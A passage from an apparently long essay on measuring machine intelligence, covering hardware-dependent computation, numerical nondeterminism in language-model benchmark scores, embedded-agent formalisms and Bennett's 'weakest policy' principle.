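Such predictions rely on the hardware doing only what its specification says. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the engineer Adrian Thompson (1997) reports what happened when a design process could also exploit chip behavior outside that specification. The experiment used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on the bits a user loads into its memory. A string of 1,800 bits configured a ten-by-ten block of cells.

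The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at a different steady voltage for each. It had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to be of obvious use. Thompson's computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the real chip, measured how well it did, and bred new strings from the better ones with occasional mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

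Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by holding others at a constant value and checking whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the hundred affected performance. Some of these had no wired route to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly impaired the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

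When Thompson loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations of evolution, performance was perfect again. The best circuit worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C.

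This is the kind of case that would support Bennett's argument. If we treat the 1,800 bits as the program and the patch of silicon as the interpreter, the same program behaved differently on two interpreters that were supposed to be identical. The ranking also changed, since the best circuit on one patch was not the best on the other. Still, the loss was only about 7%, and the circuits that swapped ranks were close relatives in an inbred population.

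The cause is fairly clear. Designers normally restrict how the parts of a chip may interact, for example by making them wait for a clock, so that its transistors act as reliable logic gates. Nothing in the evolutionary process enforced those restrictions. Thompson therefore proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would do well. Engineers can aim for independence from hardware, but it takes more resources. Thompson thinks a human designer would have needed considerably more silicon for the same job.

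### Computation that dies with its device

In 2022 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested deliberately giving up software's independence from hardware. As Kleiner recounts, Hinton imagined hardware that learns to exploit its own unknown peculiarities. What it learns is useful only on that device, so "it dies with the hardware". Hinton called this mortal computation. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that people can run it on another computer after the first one breaks.

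Suppose a network has to multiply a signal by 1.98, and each device does this with an analogue component whose strength varies slightly in manufacture. The component in one device passes on 0.9 of what it should, so the device learns a weight of 2.2, because 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98. Another device's component passes on 1.1, so it learns a weight of 1.8. Both devices now give the right result, but copying the first device's weight into the second would give 2.42, which is 22% too high. A real network has millions of such weights, and its errors could compound.

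Tying software to its hardware is attractive because it could save energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, explains that a device uses less power when its own physics does the calculation than when it simulates that calculation digitally, but manufacturing differences then unavoidably affect it. Hinton's learning method, the forward-forward algorithm, suits such devices because it only runs a network forwards, whereas the usual method, backpropagation, also sends corrections backwards. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) notes that analogue hardware would no longer need to convert its signals into digital form for that backward pass. The savings are still largely theoretical. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) assumes a digital implementation and says that purely analogue systems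 would first need a substitute for one of its standard operations.

Bennett replies to Hinton that all computation is mortal. On this view, copying a program creates a new computation, which can also end, rather than preserving the original. That may be right metaphysically, but Hinton's distinction still holds. The copied weights may or may not work on the second device, and a tester has to find out whether they do to know if a score carries over.

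Kleiner uses mortal computation in an argument about consciousness, and a parallel argument would apply to intelligence. A program is built from the operations of an instruction set, so Kleiner holds that anything that can perform the program's computation must be able to perform those operations. Animals can't perform them, since nobody can program an animal. If animals are conscious, and consciousness is a computation, then consciousness can't be the computation of any program.

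The assumption about operations is doubtful. A mechanical adding machine has no instruction set either, yet both it and a program can add. If they perform the same computation, the assumption is false. If they perform different computations that always give the same sums, the argument doesn't rule out a program that gives all the same answers as an animal, and those answers are what an intelligence test measures. Kleiner also leaves open whether digital computers could realise a mortal computation in some other way.

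A tester can't give a mortal network's weights a score that holds for every device. But the two devices in the example learned different weights by the same procedure, and a tester could run that procedure on a hundred devices and measure its average performance. The learning procedure can therefore be separated from the hardware, even though what each device learns is specific to that device.

### Why a language model's answers depend on its computer

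Language models run on digital chips, so they ought to be immortal in Hinton's sense. A model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. When a setting called temperature is zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. With exact arithmetic, it would then always give the same answer to the same question.

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

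The chips that run language models split long sums among many small processors. The split can depend on the type and number of chips and on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. Other people's requests can therefore affect how the sums for yours are rounded. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as a main reason why online models give varying answers at temperature zero. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

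In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models on twelve set-ups, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16, and BF16 rounds more coarsely than FP16. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy on two mathematics tests across the twelve set-ups.

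| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so the 9.15-point variation amounts to fewer than three of them. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point. The two DeepSeek models vary most on AIME'24 because they reason at length before answering, which gives a tiny difference more chances to change a word and, with it, the rest of the reasoning. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

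In FP32 the variation almost disappears, even though the chips and batches still differ. So most of the dependence on hardware comes from rounding coarsely to save memory and time. A published model's weights don't specify the order in which to add numbers, so two computers can both run the model correctly and still get results that differ in the last digit.

### Do rounding errors change ability?

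In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed only the number format, using the same chip throughout. Depending on the model and the test, 49% to 100% of answers differed between BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly.

Changing the number format often changes a model's text without changing the result. On a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26.2% of problems, but the two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6%. It was less consistent on 100 school mathematics problems, where it got 19 right in only one format. Nine of these were right in BF16 and ten in FP16, so its total was 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16.

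Du and colleagues found that the answers diverge where the model's two leading tokens have almost equal scores. In the smallest model they studied, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point of divergence in 30 of 59 cases. Hardware seems to break these near-ties like a coin toss, and it affects which questions a weak model gets right much more than how many. A stronger model may have fewer near-ties that change whether its answer is right. When Llama-3.2-3B answered in its normal chat format and got 66% right, only 2% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

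*Stochastic CHAOS* cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by ten percentage points or more between repeated runs at temperature zero, so the errors may not always cancel. The models in both experiments are also small by current standards. Yuan and colleagues recommend either a single run in FP32 or many runs with randomly sampled tokens, reported as an average with error bars. Averaging suits a tester who thinks of the policy as a set of probabilities, because a single answer is then only a sample from it.

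### The same model from different companies

Most people use a language model through a provider, a company that runs it on its own computers and sells access. Parikh tested whether a model stays recognisable across providers by asking it to name things such as a sound, a poet or a reptile in one word. Models answer such questions in consistent ways, and Parikh could use forty answers to identify the right model from among 94 in 92.5% of trials. Parikh then tested 96 services that each claimed to offer one of 13 open models, and the answers from 92 of them most closely matched those of the claimed model.

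One of the exceptions was selling Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In all, 22 of the 96 services differed detectably from other services offering the same model, including the four that Parikh's method did not match to their claimed model. These differences may come from how providers set up the model rather than from their hardware. Of 15 services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. Billed token counts suggest that some providers also add their own text to users' prompts.

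Test scores also differ between providers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, and found that the provider affected every model's score. Much of the difference came from refused requests, answers cut off in the middle, and length limits that were lower than advertised. Splitting a model across chips in different ways had a small but measurable effect. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that a model's name isn't enough for users to know what they are getting.

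Some providers also store the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 to save money. Gao and colleagues found that the six services doing this with gpt-oss-120B scored on average 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 than the 13 that used 16 bits. This loss is better attributed to software than to hardware, because rounding the weights produces a slightly different program, which would give its slightly worse answers on any computer. So a gap between two providers usually reflects differences in software, settings or reliability, and is very weak evidence about whether intelligence depends on chips.

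### How far a tester can ignore the hardware

Hardware has no effect on a program's score when the program's arithmetic is exact, the test has no time limit, and memory and energy use aren't counted. A chess program that examines a million positions in a fixed order before each move will choose the same moves on a phone as on a supercomputer. If it gets a minute per move instead, the faster machine will usually let it look further ahead, so its rating will depend on both the program and the machine.

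For language models, a tester can ignore differences between computers that run the models faithfully if the gap between two models is large enough. If the two DeepSeek models' BF16 scores vary independently, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 2 points on MATH500 and 10 on AIME'24. A tester who ran each model once, on unknown hardware, should not treat a gap of less than about 4 points on the first test or 20 on the second as strong evidence that one model is better. Repeated runs or FP32 would narrow these margins, but the tester would still have to check that the provider was serving the right model with the right settings.

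An analogue network that has learned its own device's quirks, or a circuit like Adrian Thompson's, needs testing on the device it will run on. The tester could ignore the choice of device only after showing that the same weights or configuration bits work on many others.

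## Can an agent that is part of its environment have a score of its own?

A tester who runs the same weights on ten devices assumes that each test ends with the same agent it started with. The standard framework guarantees this by placing the agent outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that AIXI has a fixed policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game. The player's moves can depend on everything that has appeared on the screen, so a fixed policy can still learn, but the game cannot alter the player's brain.

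The universal intelligence score treats every agent like this player. Real agents are embedded agents, which means they are part of the environment they act on, and it can change them. A robot can fall and damage its memory, and a program with permission to delete files can delete its own.

### One history, two actions

Suppose a robot sees the number 7, pulls a lever, and then has to name the number it saw. In an ordinary room, it answers 7. In another room, the lever switches on a magnet behind the wall that wipes the robot's memory, and it answers 0. The robot observes the same things and takes the same actions in both rooms until it answers, but its answers differ, so no single policy describes it in both. A tester could write a separate policy for each room, but the universal intelligence score requires the same policy in every environment.

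The problem arises only because the damage depends on something the robot doesn't observe. If pulling the lever always wiped its memory, "answer 0 after pulling the lever" would be an ordinary policy, though a bad one.

A tester can repair the framework by moving the memory into the environment. The agent is then only the rule that turns a memory reading into an answer, which is the same in both rooms. This works only as long as nothing damages the rule too. Alternatively, the tester can count the magnetic field as an observation. The two histories then differ, and forgetting when the field is on becomes part of the robot's policy. Both repairs give a well-defined score, but forgetting counts as the robot's fault only under the second.

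An environment can also react to an agent's computing rather than its actions. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Suppose one robot calculates the code for the box, while another already has the code in its memory. They give the same answer, so they have the same policy here, but the first overheats and gets nothing, while the second gets ten prizes. Soares concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure is ill-defined wherever the universe doesn't divide clearly into agent and environment. Russell and Subramanian's formula also fails in this game, because it depends on the policy and would therefore give both robots the same score.

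### Scoring only the initial code

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes the separation between agent and environment in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each moment the agent proposes its next code, and the environment determines what the code becomes, which may be the proposal, a damaged copy or an upgrade that somebody installs. An imaginary outside computer still runs the code and delivers the result at once, however much calculation it takes. They then remove that computer, so that the environment itself computes the agent. Nobody has to set a time limit, because the environment now determines how much computing the agent gets.

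They define the agent's value as

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is whatever bits occupy the agent's place in the environment at step t, including both code and memory, rather than a fixed policy. The sum runs over all possible values of those bits, and the environment ρ gives the probability of each value, given what came before. The utility u rates the history so far from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1. The best agent is the initial string π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among all strings up to a chosen length. Without that limit, the best string might be infinitely long. In practice, the limit is how much code programmers are prepared to write.

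Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart. Suppose only the next three steps count, all equally, and we don't know where the gliders are. An initial pattern whose heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step scores (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3, or about 0.81. One with a 50% chance scores (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.29.

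In this account, only π₁, the initial program, still belongs to the agent. Orseau and Ring say that whoever writes it makes the only genuine choice and that the environment computes everything afterwards, though they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. From the second step on, πₜ is just the part of the world that the utility function rates. The heart may drift out of its original square, or the rated part may cover the whole grid. Orseau and Ring leave open who the agent is by then, and the score can be defined without answering that.

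This makes several awkward cases easy to score. The robot that forgets scores high in the ordinary room and low in the room with the magnet. The robot that overheats scores zero. When GPT-6 Astra writes a script to play a game for it, nobody has to decide whether the script is part of the agent, because the script is a consequence of the initial state either way.

But π₁ has this score only in a particular world. Imagine a second world that starts by swapping two initial strings of equal length, X and Y, and then runs like the original. If the utility function ignores the swap, X and Y exchange scores. So the strings have no ranking until we specify a world that runs them. This is Bennett's point about software without an interpreter, and it holds here because the score is for a text, not a policy. Orseau and Ring allow ρ to be a weighted mixture of many environments, but the ranking would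 then depend on the weights, much as AIXI's standing depends on its reference machine.

An environment that contains the agent's code can also base rewards on that code, regardless of what the agent does. For every agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent 1. So no agent can match all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

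Soares objects that somebody has to supply ρ, which already contains our beliefs about the world, so the definition gives little guidance on how an agent should learn. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embedded agents, but they doubt that its assumptions are strong enough to make it a useful theory of intelligence. These objections are serious for someone designing an agent from the formula, but matter less to a tester, who can run two programs many times in the actual world and compare the results without writing ρ down.

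Self-reference is likewise more a problem for designing agents than for scoring them. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that can rewrite themselves and that treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive design allows such an agent to put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring's score doesn't depend on solving this problem, because an agent that procrastinates forever gets a low value if the utility function rewards finishing the task.

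### Agents that predict their own actions

In recent theory, the agent and environment still exchange actions and observations, but a single program generates both. Ordinary AIXI predicts its observations and takes its actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a variant that predicts actions and observations as one sequence. They call this the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent, but find that it can make learning harder.

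Wyeth and Hutter's simplest environment returns each action as a reward, so action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never properly learns this rule. However long the sequence runs, there are always later steps where the predictor gives the correct reward a probability well below 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

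The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever the actions are. They think this is unlikely to extend to environments with chance. Their negative result is limited too, because no program can generate the troublesome sequence of actions and joint AIXI might never choose it. A tester can still score joint AIXI in the usual way, since nothing in the model overwrites its policy.

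Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call a joint description of an agent and its environment a universe, and define expected reward for the universe as a whole. This score still belongs to the agent because, as they note, every universe can be written as a policy interacting with an environment, so the value of the universe is the value of that policy in that environment.

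An embedded agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are harder to separate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and its environment is little more than a copy of it. Describing them separately takes about 2,000 bits, but a single program of little more than 1,000 bits can produce both. A prior that favours short programs therefore assigns this pair a far higher probability than it would if it treated the two as independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every such prior links agents to environments in this way, and that there is no limit to how strong the link can be.

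This matters when an agent meets its own copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting scores higher (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But an agent that always cooperates scores 3 against its own copy, while one that always defects scores 1. Meulemans and colleagues show that an embedded agent can choose to cooperate here because it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose.

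The universal intelligence score gives an environment the same weight whichever agent is tested. A tester who used the linked prior instead would give more weight to environments that resemble the agent, so a cooperator would mostly meet cooperators and a defector would mostly meet defectors. The two would in effect take different tests, and the cooperator would score higher, although the defector would score higher if both faced the same opponents. A company planning to run thousands of copies of one model that deal with each other has good reason to prefer a test that uses the linked prior.

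Meulemans and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that modify their own policies or whose policies the environment modifies. Their theory therefore covers an agent that meets a copy of itself, but not the robot with the magnet.

### A boundary that doesn't leak

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) have the environment simulate the agent and work out when the ordinary framework still applies. Their environment is an unlimited space that can run any program and follows the same local rules everywhere, like the Game of Life. The agent is a machine made of finitely many cells, some of which hold its inputs, outputs and internal state.

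They prove that such a machine is equivalent to an ordinary agent that has a memory and acts on a world it sees only in part. The proof assumes that the machine's input cells are exactly the cells through which the outside can affect its internal state over some fixed number of steps. The magnet breaks this condition because its field reaches the robot's memory through the wall instead of through the sensors.

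In the Game of Life, the next state of any finite patch depends only on the patch and the cells around it, so a tester can always satisfy the condition by counting every surrounding cell as an input. Even drifting debris has a boundary in this sense. A tester can therefore use the condition to check whether a proposed boundary misses any outside influence, but not to decide which patch of cells to call an agent.

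Being inside the environment also limits what an agent can do. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that every embedded agent has some patterns of input and output it can't produce, because its internal state is finite. For example, a machine whose only memory is ten cells, each on or off, has 1,024 possible states, so it can't repeat back all 2,048 strings of eleven binary digits. With more cells it could repeat longer strings, but for any finite number of cells, some strings would still be too long. The universal intelligence score also ranks policies that would need unlimited memory, which no embedded agent could follow.

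The paper proposes a score for embedded agents, called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is again the length of the shortest program, and in the second term that program can use a record of the agent's past. If an agent's next thousand moves take 500 bits to describe from scratch and 100 bits with that record, its interactivity is 400 bits. An agent that repeats one move scores almost nothing because its future is simple. So does an agent that picks moves by coin toss, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment itself as the reference machine. This is a natural choice for comparing agents in one environment, but it puts the scores of agents in different environments on different scales.

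Nobody can compute interactivity exactly, so the experiments instead measured how much an agent reduced its prediction errors by continuing to learn. The agent observed only its own actions, so the setup comes unusually close to testing an agent with no outside environment. Deep linear networks maintained their scores and did better with more layers, while a nonlinear network's score collapsed.

This is weak evidence about intelligence in general. A linear network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has. The component that predicted the agent's behaviour was also linear, which may have favoured the linear network. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that high interactivity indicates a capacity to learn other behaviour, but they describe this as speculation.

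### Who draws the boundary?

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer makes four choices before calling something an agent. One is where to draw the system's boundary. The observer needs the other three to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions, whether it has a goal, and whether it adapts. Together, the four choices make up a frame of reference.

A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. To deny that it has a goal, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. Similarly, a policy that always gives the same action for the same input is adaptive if adapting means any change of output, but not if it means a change in the rule. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables an observer includes in a causal model.

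Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument mainly shows that somebody has to choose. They offer no formal proof and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest comparing frames by how well each one predicts or explains a system's behaviour. If one frame predicts a thermostat better than another, that is a reason to use it, so the choice isn't arbitrary. The paper is about agency, and it leaves open how agency relates to intelligence.

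*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as embodied if its sensors, policy and actuators are all part of the environment's state. The agent is "sensitive" to anything in the environment that changes how those parts work. This makes embodiment a matter of degree. Even an ordinary simulated learner is slightly embodied, because rewards change its policy, but nothing in its world can alter its learning algorithm or its set of possible actions. A simulated creature that has to find some resource to keep its eyesight is more embodied. Living organisms are the most embodied, since the world can change any part of them.

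A tester can use this scale to judge how well a fixed policy describes the agent. It also matters whether the tester can undo damage. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can't recover by itself. A tester with a backup can restart a program from the same initial state a hundred times, even if every run destroys it, but can't do this with a rat.

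Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that an embodied agent's boundary is negotiable and can grow to include other agents that reliably coordinate with it. They present this as a theory of how care for others might arise, not as an experimental finding. It would be a poor rule for scoring, because an agent could raise its score during a test by coordinating with a capable agent whose successes would then count as its own. Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting a notebook as part of a person's mind raise a similar difficulty if the person can start to meet them partway through an exam.

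### Relative, or arbitrary?

A program that learns Atari games from the screen usually shrinks the image before its neural network processes it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that we can count the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the environment. This choice doesn't change what the program does, but it generally changes the optimal value function, which gives the most reward an agent can expect after each action in each situation.

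Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and a tiny mark on the screen shows which. Shrinking the image erases the mark, so the program wins half the time, whether we count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. But its share of the best possible result depends on that choice. If the shrinking is part of the agent, the program achieves 50% of what is possible, because a perfect agent would win every time. If it is part of the environment, the program achieves 100%, because no agent could do better.

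Jiang shows that mathematical guarantees can also depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. In one example, a learner can't distinguish two equally common situations, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. It has only one action, so it earns 0.5 on average. A standard theorem guarantees at least 0.5 if we draw the boundary after the step that blurs the two situations together, but only −0.5 if we draw it before. Jiang then gives an analysis whose guarantee is the same wherever the boundary lies, so some of the apparent dependence on the boundary comes from the method of analysis.

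The dependence that remains makes an agent's score relative in the same way that speed is relative. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Neither figure is arbitrary, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Agents' scores are harder to convert. Knowing Otto's score with his notebook would not have let anyone calculate his score without it. Because of the interaction effect, a tester who moves the boundary usually has to run the test again.

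In practice, drawing a boundary between agent and environment means deciding what to keep the same across tests. A tester who counts the image-shrinking step as part of the Atari player should keep it while changing the games. A tester who counts it as part of the environment should try other image sizes too. If both report what they kept the same, they can agree on every result even if they disagree about where the agent ends.

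A score becomes arbitrary if the tester moves the boundary after seeing the result. Suppose a model writes two scripts, and one wins a game while the other crashes. A tester could inflate the model's score by counting the successful script as part of the agent and attributing the crash to the environment. Orseau and Ring's method prevents this because it fixes the boundary before the test begins and counts both scripts as consequences of the same initial code.

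## Can the whole system be measured instead?

Bennett tries to avoid drawing a boundary at all, even one fixed before the test, by describing program, machine and surroundings in a single formalism. In the notation used earlier, performance was f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that interprets it, and f₃ is the world, which determines how well the result performs. To avoid computational dualism, Bennett rearranges this as f₂(f₃(f₁)). The interpreter f₂ now stands for the laws of nature, the environment f₃ runs on those laws, and the mind f₁ happens inside the environment.

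Bennett calls this approach pancomputational enactivism because it combines the enactive account of thinking with the idea that every physical system, even a rock, is a computer.

### Facts, bodies and statements

The formalism starts with states of the environment, which here includes the agent, and assumes only that the states differ from one another. For example, a world consisting of two switches, a and b, each on or off, has four states. A fact is the set of states in which it holds. "Switch a is on" is a set of two states, one with b on and one with b off. "The switches match" is also a set of two, one with both on and one with both off.

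A vocabulary is a selection of facts that stands for a body or a machine. Bennett imagines a maze robot that can turn right but not left. Its vocabulary can include "wall close" and "pivot right", but not "pivot left". The robot doesn't store these facts as descriptions of itself. In Bennett's example, a bent knee is the fact that the knee is bent, not a representation of it.

Suppose a machine connected to the two switches has a vocabulary of five facts: a, not-a, b, not-b and a=b. Here "a" means that switch a is on, and "a=b" means that the switches match. A statement is any selection of these facts that can be true together. {a, not-b} is a statement, but {a, not-b, a=b} is not, because no state makes all three true. This vocabulary gives 16 statements, including the empty one.

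Adding facts to a statement makes it more specific. Bennett calls the result a completion, and counts every statement as a completion of itself. A statement's extension is the set of all its completions. The extension of {b} has five members: {b}, {a, b}, {not-a, b}, {b, a=b} and {a, b, a=b}.

### Tasks and weak policies

A task consists of some inputs and their correct outputs. An input is an incomplete description of the world, and an output is one of its completions. Suppose the machine should turn on switch b whenever it finds switch a on. The input is {a}, and the correct outputs are {a, b} and {a, b, a=b}.

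So far, "policy" has meant a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. Bennett uses the word for a statement that limits which outputs a system can produce. A policy in this sense is correct if the completions it shares with the inputs are exactly the correct outputs, and two policies meet this condition.

| Correct policy | Its extension | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| {b} | {b}, {a, b}, {not-a, b}, {b, a=b}, {a, b, a=b} | 5 |
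| {a, b} | {a, b}, {a, b, a=b} | 2 |

A policy's weakness is the size of its extension, so a weaker policy rules out less. The policies {b} and {a, b} both do the right thing when a is on, but they differ on an input the machine has not seen, {not-a}. The policy {b} still allows the output {not-a, b}, so the machine turns b on. The policy {a, b} allows no output, because no statement can contain both a and not-a. If the machine was supposed to turn b on in every case, only the weaker policy, {b}, generalises.

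Bennett equates intelligence with generalising from few examples. Given enough examples, even a lookup table can answer correctly, so correct answers alone don't show intelligence. Legg and Hutter, however, would accept a large enough table as intelligent. Bennett advises a learner to choose the weakest policy that fits the examples, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

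This is a rival to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. How simple a statement is doesn't determine how much it asserts. Bennett's example, "all things are blue crabs", is simple but makes a very strong claim.

### Testing weakness against simplicity

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) compared the two principles on binary arithmetic. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the output, enough for two numbers from 0 to 3 and their sum or product. Addition and multiplication each have 16 such strings. In each trial, a program saw some of the complete strings and had to work out a rule for restoring a bit removed from the same position in all 16.

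The program found the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted the examples. A rule succeeded only if it reproduced all 16 strings exactly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

| Operation | Examples seen | Success of weakest rule | Success of shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
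| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did better in every row, and with 14 examples the gap is far too large to be due to chance. It also came closer when it failed. After six examples of addition, it recovered 75% of the correct strings on average, compared with 48% for the shortest rule.

Bennett summarises these results as a success rate between 110% and 500% of the shortest rule's. Later papers mistakenly call this an "improvement" of 110% to 500%, but 110% of a rate is an improvement of only 10%. The 500% comes from success rates of 5% and 1%, or roughly a dozen successes against two or three. For addition, the ratio between the two success rates in the table rises from 1.1 to 2.8 as the examples increase, which contradicts Bennett's claim that weakness helps more when there are fewer examples.

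These problems are very small, and a rule's length depends on the logical notation the program uses. The results are still useful evidence that weakness can be a better guide than length, because addition and multiplication are problems people care about, not random puzzles.

However, the experiment did not measure a whole system. Bennett changed only the principle for choosing a rule and kept the program, vocabulary and problems the same, as someone who believed in measuring software separately would have done.

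### Is an equal weighting neutral?

Bennett also offers a proof that choosing the weakest policy gives the best chance of generalising. The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption by saying that the environment determines what exists but does not favour some goals over others, and that any other distribution would mean it did.

Giving every task the same probability is still a way of weighting tasks, and the weights depend on what counts as one task. Bennett defines a task as a set of inputs paired with a set of correct outputs. For any set of inputs, a policy allows exactly one set of outputs, so it is correct for exactly one task with those inputs. If all pairs are equally likely, every policy that fits the examples therefore has the same chance of generalising, however weak or strong it is.

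The switches show how this happens. Suppose the machine has learned from the input {a} and now faces a larger task with the inputs {a} and {not-a}. The policy {b} is correct if {not-a, b} is the only right answer to {not-a}, while {a, b} is correct if {not-a} has no right answer. Each policy is correct for one task, so they tie. Someone could reasonably exclude tasks with unanswerable inputs because they seem odd, which would put {b} ahead here, but that would be a decision about which tasks matter.

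Bennett credits Nora Belrose with noticing that the original proof miscounted the tasks. The corrected proof counts tasks with the same correct outputs as one, on the grounds that they have the same goal in different circumstances. Bennett's formula then calculates a policy's number of tasks as 2 to the power of the number of statements the policy allows beyond the completions of the known inputs. The policy {b} allows three such statements, {b}, {not-a, b} and {b, a=b}, so it gets 2³, or 8 tasks. The policy {a, b} allows none, so it gets 2⁰, or 1.

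So weakness does best if we spread probability evenly over goals, but not if we spread it evenly over pairs of inputs and outputs. Both choices sound impartial, so a tester who wants an even spread still has to decide what to spread probability over. Hibbard ran into a similar problem with the universal intelligence score, when equal weights for a large class of environments gave every agent the same score.

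The tasks that a real system faces aren't evenly distributed either. Bennett accepts that another principle could do better on particular combinations of known and unknown tasks. A company choosing software for a warehouse robot would want to know how well the software learns warehouse tasks, even if it learned the average conceivable task badly.

### The vocabulary changes the count

The policies {a} and {b} each have a weakness of 5, as we might expect, since nothing about the two switches favours one over the other. If we add the single fact "a is on and b is off" to the vocabulary, it can join statements that contain a, but not statements that contain b. The extension of {a} gains two members, so the weakness of {a} rises to 7, while that of {b} stays at 5.

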